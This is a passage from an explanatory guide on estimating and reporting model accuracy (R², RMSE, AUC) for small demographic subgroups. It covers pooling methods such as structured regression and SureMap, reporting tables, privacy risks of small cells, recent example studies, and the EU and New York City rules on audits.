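The pooled estimate for the smallest group contains almost no information about that group and mostly reflects how well the model predicts for other people. In the invented table, the R² on wellbeing for the five non-binary people is −0.68, but it rises to 0.85 if the fifth person is left out. The pooled estimate, which is pulled toward the average of 0.30, rises only from 0.28 to 0.31.

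The standard error of a pooled estimate can also mislead. Under the same assumptions, it is about 0.05 for a group of five, smaller than the standard error of the raw result for a group of 200. Almost all of that precision comes from assuming that the groups' true R² values rarely lie far apart. If the standard deviation between groups were 0.15 instead of 0.05, the weight on a group's own result would rise from 2 to 16 percent for a group of five and from 18 to 66 percent for a group of 50. Evaluators usually have to estimate this standard deviation from the table, and the estimate is poor when there are few groups. In the example with eight R² values, the estimate is 0, so partial pooling would give all eight groups an R² of 0.30.

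### Borrowing from similar groups

Moving every group's estimate towards one overall average ignores useful information from related groups. If a model predicts badly for women and badly for people over 80, it probably predicts badly for women over 80, even if the test data include only six of them.

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, applied this idea to models that predict a yes/no outcome, such as whether a patient will return to hospital. They fit a second model of how the predicted scores are distributed among people of each age, sex and race, separately for "yes" and "no" outcomes. They then simulate many scores from this second model and use them to calculate the error rates. If it describes held-out scores worse than a simple curve drawn separately for each group, they recommend going back to separate estimates. They left numerical outcomes to future work,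 so the method does not produce an R².

The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues works on the table itself instead. In their test with diabetes patients, a model predicted who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, and the groups were the 32 combinations of four races, four age bands and two genders. The steps are:

1. Calculate the score, such as accuracy, separately for each of the 32 groups.
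2. Estimate the noise in each score. A bootstrap within a tiny group is unreliable, so combine the bootstrap results of all groups into one figure, and divide it by each group's size.
3. Describe each group by a list of features. There is one for each race, age band and gender, one for each of the 32 combinations, and a few for other characteristics, such as the average number of previous hospital stays.
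4. Fit a regression that predicts the 32 scores from these features, in which less noisy scores count for more. Add a penalty for large coefficients (the lasso), so that a feature gets a coefficient only if it improves the fit enough.
5. Choose the size of the penalty by cross-validation. With no penalty, the regression reproduces the 32 separate scores, and with a very large one it gives every group the same score.

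The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 is then the sum of a general level, adjustments for being Hispanic, being a woman and being over 80, and a further adjustment for the combination if the data support one.

Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so they knew the true scores, and drew 20 test sets of 5,000 from it. Structured regression was much more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its 95 percent intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, and were up to 20 percent narrower than the usual ones. Model-based metrics had even narrower intervals, but these missed the true value too often. Simple partial pooling towards one average did about as well as structured regression, and marginally better in the larger groups. Much of the improvement therefore came from pooling itself.

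Regression can also test whether a group defined by both race and gender has an error rate that the separate effects of race and gender don't explain. Herlihy and colleagues tested this on five commercial speech-recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings of 105 Black and White speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, error rates seemed to depend on the particular combination of race and gender. When they first averaged each speaker's recordings, separate adjustments for race and gender were enough, so the extra effect had depended on counting the same speakers many times.

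### SureMap and several test sets at once

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) also adds up adjustments but sets their sizes differently. For groups defined by sex and age, it assumes that each group's true score is the sum of a general level, an effect of sex, an effect of age and an effect of the particular combination. Each of these four terms has its own variance, which plays the role of τ². If the variance for sex is near zero, for example, women and men are not treated as separate families of groups. Three attributes need eight variances.

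To choose them, SureMap uses a formula called Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the total squared error of the pooled scores without setting any data aside. The calculation is easiest to follow with the eight R² values from 0.14 to 0.46 and one weight, w, for all of them:

estimated error = (1 − w)² × 6.9 − 8 + 2 × 8 × w

The 6.9 is the sum of the eight values' squared distances from 0.30, divided by the squared standard error, and 8 is the number of groups. The first term grows as pooling moves the scores away from the data. The last term is a penalty for following the data, including its noise. The estimated error is 8 if every group keeps its own result (w = 1), 1.7 if w is one half, and −1.1 if every group gets the average (w = 0). A real squared error cannot be negative, but this estimate can be because it is noisy. It is lowest at complete pooling. SureMap minimises the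 same kind of estimate over several variances at once, using a standard optimisation program.

Khodak and colleagues compared SureMap with four alternatives: a separate score for each group, one average for everyone, an older pooling method and structured regression. SureMap was clearly the most accurate on hospital records and census data, with the greatest gains in groups with little data. On speech recordings, it was about as accurate as the older pooling method. It also ran 10 to 100 times faster than structured regression.

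SureMap's more distinctive use is with several test sets at once. Companies often buy the same model and test it on their own customers, and each has too few people in some groups. SureMap estimates a typical set of group scores across all the companies, then pulls each company's results towards it. The companies need to share only the number of people and average score in each group and an estimate of the noise, not individual records.

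Khodak and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and treated 49 other states and Puerto Rico as separate test sets. With a tenth of the data, combining the test sets roughly halved the typical error of scores calculated separately, and gave more accurate scores in 48 of the 50 places. On 20 sets of speech recordings, combining them cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in every set. Combining even two test sets was better than analysing each alone.

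An obvious use of SureMap would be to combine results from several employers who all use the interview model to predict job ratings. Combining the wellbeing and job-rating columns of one table is a different problem, because SureMap treats the noise in different test sets as independent. Both columns come from the same 300 people, so an error in one may well accompany an error in the other.

### Pooling R² through its two parts

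Structured regression and SureMap were designed mainly for scores that are averages over people, such as accuracy, where each person contributes a 1 or a 0. The MSE is also an average over people, but R² is based on a ratio, and in small groups it can take values like −8 that would distort any average.

Evaluators can pool the MSE and the outcome variance separately and then calculate R² from the results. It is better to pool the logarithms of both, because a few people with very large errors can dominate an average of squared errors. Khodak and colleagues had this problem when they tested a model that predicts the length of a hospital stay. SureMap estimated the groups' average absolute error more accurately than the other methods but was no better at estimating MSE, and they suggest transforming such data first. Logarithms also make the assumption that all groups have equally noisy data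 more plausible, since the noise in an MSE grows with the MSE.

If the MSE and the variance for wellbeing each typically differ by about 20 percent between groups, τ² is 0.04 on the logarithmic scale. For the five non-binary people, σ² is roughly 2/5 for the MSE and 2/4 for the variance if errors and scores are normally distributed. The variance has 4 in the denominator because estimating the mean uses one degree of freedom.

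| | The group's own result | Women and men together | Weight on own result | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 13.4 | 54.6 | 9% | 48.0 |
| Outcome variance | 10 | 83.7 | 7% | 71.5 |
| R² | −0.68 | 0.35 | | 0.33 |

(The variance of 10 divides by four people instead of five. The R² of −0.68 uses the earlier variance of 8.)

The pooled R² is 1 − 48.0/71.5 = 0.33. This is a much more sensible guess than −0.68, but more than nine-tenths of the weight is on women and men. To get a confidence interval, evaluators would have to resample people and repeat the whole calculation each time, because the MSE and the variance come from the same people. With five people, that interval has all the weaknesses of an ordinary bootstrap interval.

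### When one group really is different

The main objection to pooling is that it can hide the disparities evaluators are looking for. In the speech data, Black men had the highest error rates, and structured regression moved their estimates towards the average. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that SureMap is "biased towards *less disparity*" and could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness.

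Suppose the true R² is 0.05 for one group of 50 people and averages 0.30 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between them. The pooled estimate for the exceptional group will average about 0.26. The R² calculated from that group alone would typically be wrong by only about 0.06, so pooling makes the estimate much worse for the group the model predicts worst. For an ordinary group of 50, pooling cuts the typical error from about 0.11 to 0.05. Methods that minimise the average error over all groups will therefore pool, despite the larger error for the exceptional group.

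The weight on a group's own result rises as data accumulate. With 500 people the estimate for the exceptional group would average 0.13, and with 5,000 it would average 0.06. But this doesn't help a group that will never have 500 people in the test data.

Separate scores can also make an exceptional group hard to spot. If 24 groups of 50 people all had a true R² of 0.30, the lowest observed R² would be about 0.09 on average. An observed 0.05 would hardly stand out, and evaluators who investigated every such result would spend most of their time on chance differences. They can keep both the separate and pooled results and look for groups where the two are far apart. Here the group's R² of 0.05 is 0.25 below the average, and the expected standard deviation, including noise and true variation, is √(0.0118 + 0.0025) = 0.12. About one group in 27 would be that far from the average in either direction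 by chance, or roughly one in a table of 24. The result is a good reason to recruit more people from that group and test the model on them, but it is not yet evidence that the model fails them.

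## Writing the report

The first table for the invented interview model gave only a head count and an R² for each cell. Readers needed a few more columns to tell whether a low R² came from large errors or from a group whose members had similar scores, and whether chance could explain a gap between cells.

### The columns a cell needs

- The number of people who have both a prediction and a true score.
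- The mean and variance of their true scores.
- The RMSE, in the units of the criterion.
- The mean shift, with a plus sign if predictions are too high on average and a minus sign if they are too low.
- R², with a sentence that defines it.
- A 95 percent confidence interval for R², and preferably one for the RMSE, with the method used.

A note above the table should list the criteria, the source of the test data, the minimum group size for calculating R², and whether the evaluators chose the groups before seeing any results. Barocas and colleagues argue that others can interpret an evaluation only if its designers explain such choices and what they gave up by making them.

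Here is the invented table in this form, with a minimum of 50 people for R². The means are new, and so are the variances, RMSEs and mean shifts for job ratings.

| Criterion | Subgroup | People | Mean | Variance | RMSE (interval) | Mean shift | R² (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Women | 160 | 61 | 100 | 7.7 (7.0 to 8.7) | 0.0 | 0.40 (0.28 to 0.52) |
| Wellbeing | Men | 133 | 63 | 64 | 6.9 (6.2 to 7.9) | −1.6 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) |
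| Job rating | Women | 160 | 62 | 144 | 11.4 (10.3 to 12.9) | +0.2 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.17) |
| Job rating | Men | 133 | 61 | 150 | 11.5 (10.3 to 13.1) | −0.3 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.22) |
| Both | Non-binary people | 5 | too few | too few | too few | too few | too few |
| Both | People who described their gender another way | 2 | too few | too few | too few | too few | too few |

Few of the six hasty conclusions in the opening section survive.

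| Hasty conclusion | What the fuller table supports |
|---|---|
| The model makes larger errors about men's wellbeing, so it is unfair to men. | The errors were slightly smaller for men. The model improved less on guessing the mean for men, but that gap could be chance. Its predictions for men were about 1.6 points too low. |
| The wellbeing predictions are worse than useless for the two smallest groups. | The test included too few of these people to say. |
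| Job-rating predictions are about equally accurate for women and men, and very slightly better for men. | The RMSEs were almost identical. The true gap in R² could plausibly be 0.10 in women's favour or 0.16 in men's. |
| The model is excellent at predicting the job ratings of the two smallest groups. | Again, there were too few people to say. |
| An interview contains more information about wellbeing than about performance at work. | For women, the model predicted the wellbeing questionnaire clearly better than it predicted supervisors' ratings. For men, the difference could be chance. Ratings may also be a poor measure of performance. |
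| An employer could safely use the job-rating predictions for seven people and should think twice about the other 293. | The employer should think twice about all 300. For women and men, the model cuts the typical error only from about 12 points to about 11.5. |

### What to do with two people, or five

The two rows marked "too few" show one of several ways to handle groups so small that one person's data can determine their R², and each way has a drawback.

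Leaving a small group's R² blank and giving its count avoids publishing a meaningless number. But the model still makes predictions about these people, and readers can easily take a blank to mean "no problem found". If later tests also include only five non-binary people, the row will stay blank and nobody will learn whether the model works for them. Evaluators should say next to the blank that there is no evidence for using the predictions on this group. They should also set the minimum group size before seeing the results, so that they can't blank out a small cell because its result looks bad. Deleting the row is worse, because readers would not know that the test included anyone other than women and men.

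**Merging groups** produces a figure, but the figure may not be useful. Merging the group of five with the group of two gives a wellbeing R² of −0.96, based on only seven people. They share only the fact that they did not describe themselves as women or men, so even a precise figure for an "other" category might describe neither group. Merging can make sense for neighbouring age bands, where there is some reason to expect similar errors. Merging gender groups hides both of them, and readers cannot separate them again.

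**Describing individual errors in words** is more informative. The evaluators could write that the wellbeing prediction was within 5 points for four of the five non-binary people and between 5 and 10 points too high for the fifth. This is accurate and doesn't imply an estimate for other non-binary people. However, readers may remember a striking case and treat it as typical. The description also reveals something about individuals, so the evaluators should ask them first.

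**Collecting more data** is the only option that can answer the question. If recruitment is random and the mix of people stays the same, it would take about 3,000 participants to find 50 non-binary people and about 7,500 to find 50 people who described their gender another way. Recruiting from the groups directly takes far fewer participants, but those who come forward may differ from the rest of their group, and a small community has to answer yet another survey. Evaluators can also combine results from tests over several years, as long as the model has not changed.

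A pooled estimate could also fill the gap, but for a group of five people it would depend almost entirely on other groups' results, so it belongs in a separate column with a label that makes this clear.

For the invented model, I would leave the statistics blank, report the counts, and advise against using the predictions for these seven people until there is a larger test. If the five agree, a note can describe their errors in general terms.

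### How a table can reveal someone's score

If the evaluators publish a mean wellbeing score of 51 for the group of two, the person who scored 50 knows that the other scored 52. If they also publish the outcome variance of 1, anyone can work out both scores, because only 50 and 52 have that mean and variance. Leaving out the mean and the variance does not solve the problem, because an RMSE of 3 and an R² of −8 imply a variance of 9 ÷ 9 = 1. The person who scored 50 can then work out that the other scored either 48 or 52.

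Readers can also recover a missing cell by subtraction. The mean wellbeing of all 300 people is 61.67, so their scores add up to 18,501. The women's scores add up to 9,760 and the men's to 8,379, which leaves 362 for the other seven people. If the report also gives the mean of 52 for the five non-binary people, their total is 260, which leaves 102 for the last two, an average of 51. If the overall mean were rounded to 61.7, readers could only work out that this average is between 48 and 63.

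Descriptions in words can reveal as much as numbers. If the report says that both wellbeing predictions in the group of two were exactly 3 points too high, an employer who has the predictions, 53 and 55, can subtract 3 from each and obtain two confidential questionnaire scores. The sentence about the five people uses ranges for this reason.

People who release the underlying data face the same problem on a larger scale. In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) published phone and smartwatch records from 11,894 people. They removed postcodes, merged some race and ethnicity categories, dropped four rare outcomes, and shifted each person's dates by a random number of weeks. These steps protect participants but prevent later evaluators from testing a model on the finer groups.

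### Four recent examples

The model of Alzheimer's disease from the opening section comes from Moayedikia, Fin and Wiil (2025), in *Dual-Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Prognostication*. They reported R² for three pairs of groups:

| Patients | Number | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,005 | 0.382 |
| Men | 952 | 0.371 |
| Aged 70 or under | 923 | 0.398 |
| Aged over 70 | 1,034 | 0.363 |
| Fewer years of education than the median | 699 | 0.299 |
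| At least the median | 1,258 | 0.438 |

They gave the counts but no intervals for these values. The standard error formula for R² suggests that the gap between women and men lies between −0.06 and 0.08, the age gap between −0.03 and 0.10, and the education gap between 0.07 and 0.21. The true intervals are probably a little wider, since only 1,620 of the 1,957 patients had enough visits for this part of the analysis. Only the education gap is clearly larger than chance would produce.

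Moayedikia and colleagues suggest that education builds up a reserve in the brain, so that educated patients decline more consistently. They did not test this, and the R² values in the table are for initial symptom severity, not the rate of decline. Outcome variances and RMSEs for each group would have helped, because less educated patients could have a lower R² with errors of the same size if their severity varied less.

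A column for the mean shift would also have been useful. Across all patients in a separate test set, the correlation between predicted and actual severity was 0.718, which squares to 0.52, but R² was 0.39. The predictions were therefore at the wrong level or on the wrong scale, and a breakdown could have shown which groups were affected.

Shafiq, Dang and colleagues (2026) reported more detail in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis*. Their model answers 1,443 yes/no questions about emergency patients, such as whether someone will need intensive care. For each sex, age band and ethnic group, they reported the number of patients, the AUC with a bootstrap interval, the calibration error (how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies), and the event rate (the share of "yes" cases). The event rate can replace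 both the mean and variance columns because it is the mean of a yes/no outcome and determines its variance.

The interval matters most for the 511 Hispanic patients. Their AUC of 0.822 was the lowest of any group, but its interval runs from 0.774 to 0.923. Shafiq and colleagues conclude that the data cannot show whether the model really works worse for them, and call for further evaluation before anyone uses it. (They also write that this interval contains the estimate of every other ethnic group, but the 0.929 for Black patients is just above it.)

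Their comparison of groups is weaker because it relies on whether intervals overlap, though they acknowledge that this is not a formal test. The intervals for Black patients (0.903 to 0.942) and White patients (0.873 to 0.906) barely overlap. Judging by the interval widths, the gap of 0.037 is nearly three standard errors, which would be significant in a single test but not after a Bonferroni correction for all 21 comparisons.

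Schuetz and colleagues tested several models on 32 outcomes from the wearable data and published scores for women, men, people under 40 and people aged 40 or over. The score is the percentage by which a model reduces the error of a simple linear model in the same group. XGBoost scored 14.9 for the 343 women (interval 9.2 to 23.3) and 10.9 for the 1,331 men (interval 7.9 to 13.1). Like R², this score is relative to each group's own baseline, so it does not show which group had the smaller errors.

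The benchmark leaves an outcome out of a group's average when its score is undefined for that group. This is unavoidable, since nobody can measure how well a model detects heart failure in a group where no one has it. But two groups' averages may then cover different outcomes, so readers need a list of the outcomes omitted for each group. Schuetz and colleagues did not report results by ethnicity, explaining that only 3,769 of the 11,894 participants had stated theirs.

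The fourth example involves the same choice, though it is not about prediction. In *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), 1,060 people each had five short chats with a language model and rated how masculine or feminine it seemed. The participants included 585 women, 450 men, 15 non-binary people, 3 genderfluid people and 1 agender person. Fadaei and colleagues thought it would be "irresponsible" to plot the smaller groups' answers beside those of women and men.

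The language models played seven levels of gender, from very masculine to very feminine, so 15 people with five chats each supply about 11 ratings per level, compared with more than 400 from the women. These small numbers support Fadaei and colleagues' decision to publish the counts and describe in words what these participants wrote, instead of reporting average ratings. One participant had qualified a rating with "if we're talking specifically Man/Woman and ignoring Nonbinary", which suggests that the rating scale did not suit everybody. An average would have hidden that, but without one readers can't tell whether these participants' ratings differed from the others.

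### What guidelines and laws ask for

The main guideline for medical prediction models is the 27-item checklist in Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), *TRIPOD+AI statement*, which replaces a 2015 version. The item on performance now recommends evaluating key subgroups. Collins and colleagues also say that test data should be representative of the people on whom doctors will use the model. That is sensible for an overall R², but evaluators may also need stratified sampling to draw conclusions about small groups.

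Researchers do not always follow the guideline. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data from breast cancer*, a 2026 review, checked nine studies against it. One fully reported its approach to fairness, and six did not report on fairness at all.

The European Union's AI Act will require companies that sell high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must include, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used. The clause does not specify a measure, a minimum group size or an interval, so the invented model's first table might well satisfy it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the starting date has been postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028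 for systems under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own safety laws.

New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get a bias audit every year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people in each category of sex, race and ethnicity, or gives them a high score, and divides each rate by the highest one (Inside Privacy, *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*). The city has a rule about small groups, but nobody has to check whether the scores predict performance at work, so a tool that scored applicants at random would do well in the audit.

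The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (NYC DCWP, 2023), from the city's consumer and worker protection department, allows auditors to leave a category out of these ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023) note in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* that this matches federal guidelines on employee selection. According to the National Law Review, the published summary must still justify the exclusion and give the category's number of applicants and its rate.

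A percentage is a statistically poor threshold for leaving out small groups. Among 300 people, 2 percent is six, so the auditor could leave out a group of five but would have to include a group of nine, where one person changes the rate by 11 points. Among 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough to estimate an R² of 0.30 to within about 0.03. The requirement to publish an excluded category's rate also creates a privacy problem. If the category contains two people and the rate is 50 percent, each of them knows whether the tool selected the other.

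### Claiming the right amount

Even a good table needs sentences to explain it, and many readers will see only those. For the gap between women and men on wellbeing, this claims too much:

> The model is biased against men.

This claims too little, because it leaves readers to draw the same conclusion for themselves:

> R² was 0.40 for women and 0.25 for men.

This is about right:

> Compared with guessing each group's average, the model reduced squared error by 40 percent for 160 women and by 25 percent for 133 men. The gap of 15 percentage points could be due to chance (95 percent interval −2 to 32). Typical errors were similar, at 7.7 points for women and 6.9 for men, but predictions for men were 1.6 points too low on average.

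For the smallest groups, "the model does not work for non-binary people" claims too much, and "we excluded other groups because of sample size" too little. The evaluators could write:

> The test included five non-binary people and two people who described their gender another way, too few to estimate the model's accuracy for either group. We advise against using its predictions for them until a larger test has been done.

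When a gap is large enough to be real, the sentence reporting it should also mention any other explanation that the evaluators could not rule out. Barocas and colleagues give an example from a 2019 test of face-recognition systems by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The systems failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or White people. The institute reported the difference and added that it might have arisen because the time between the two photographs differed between groups.
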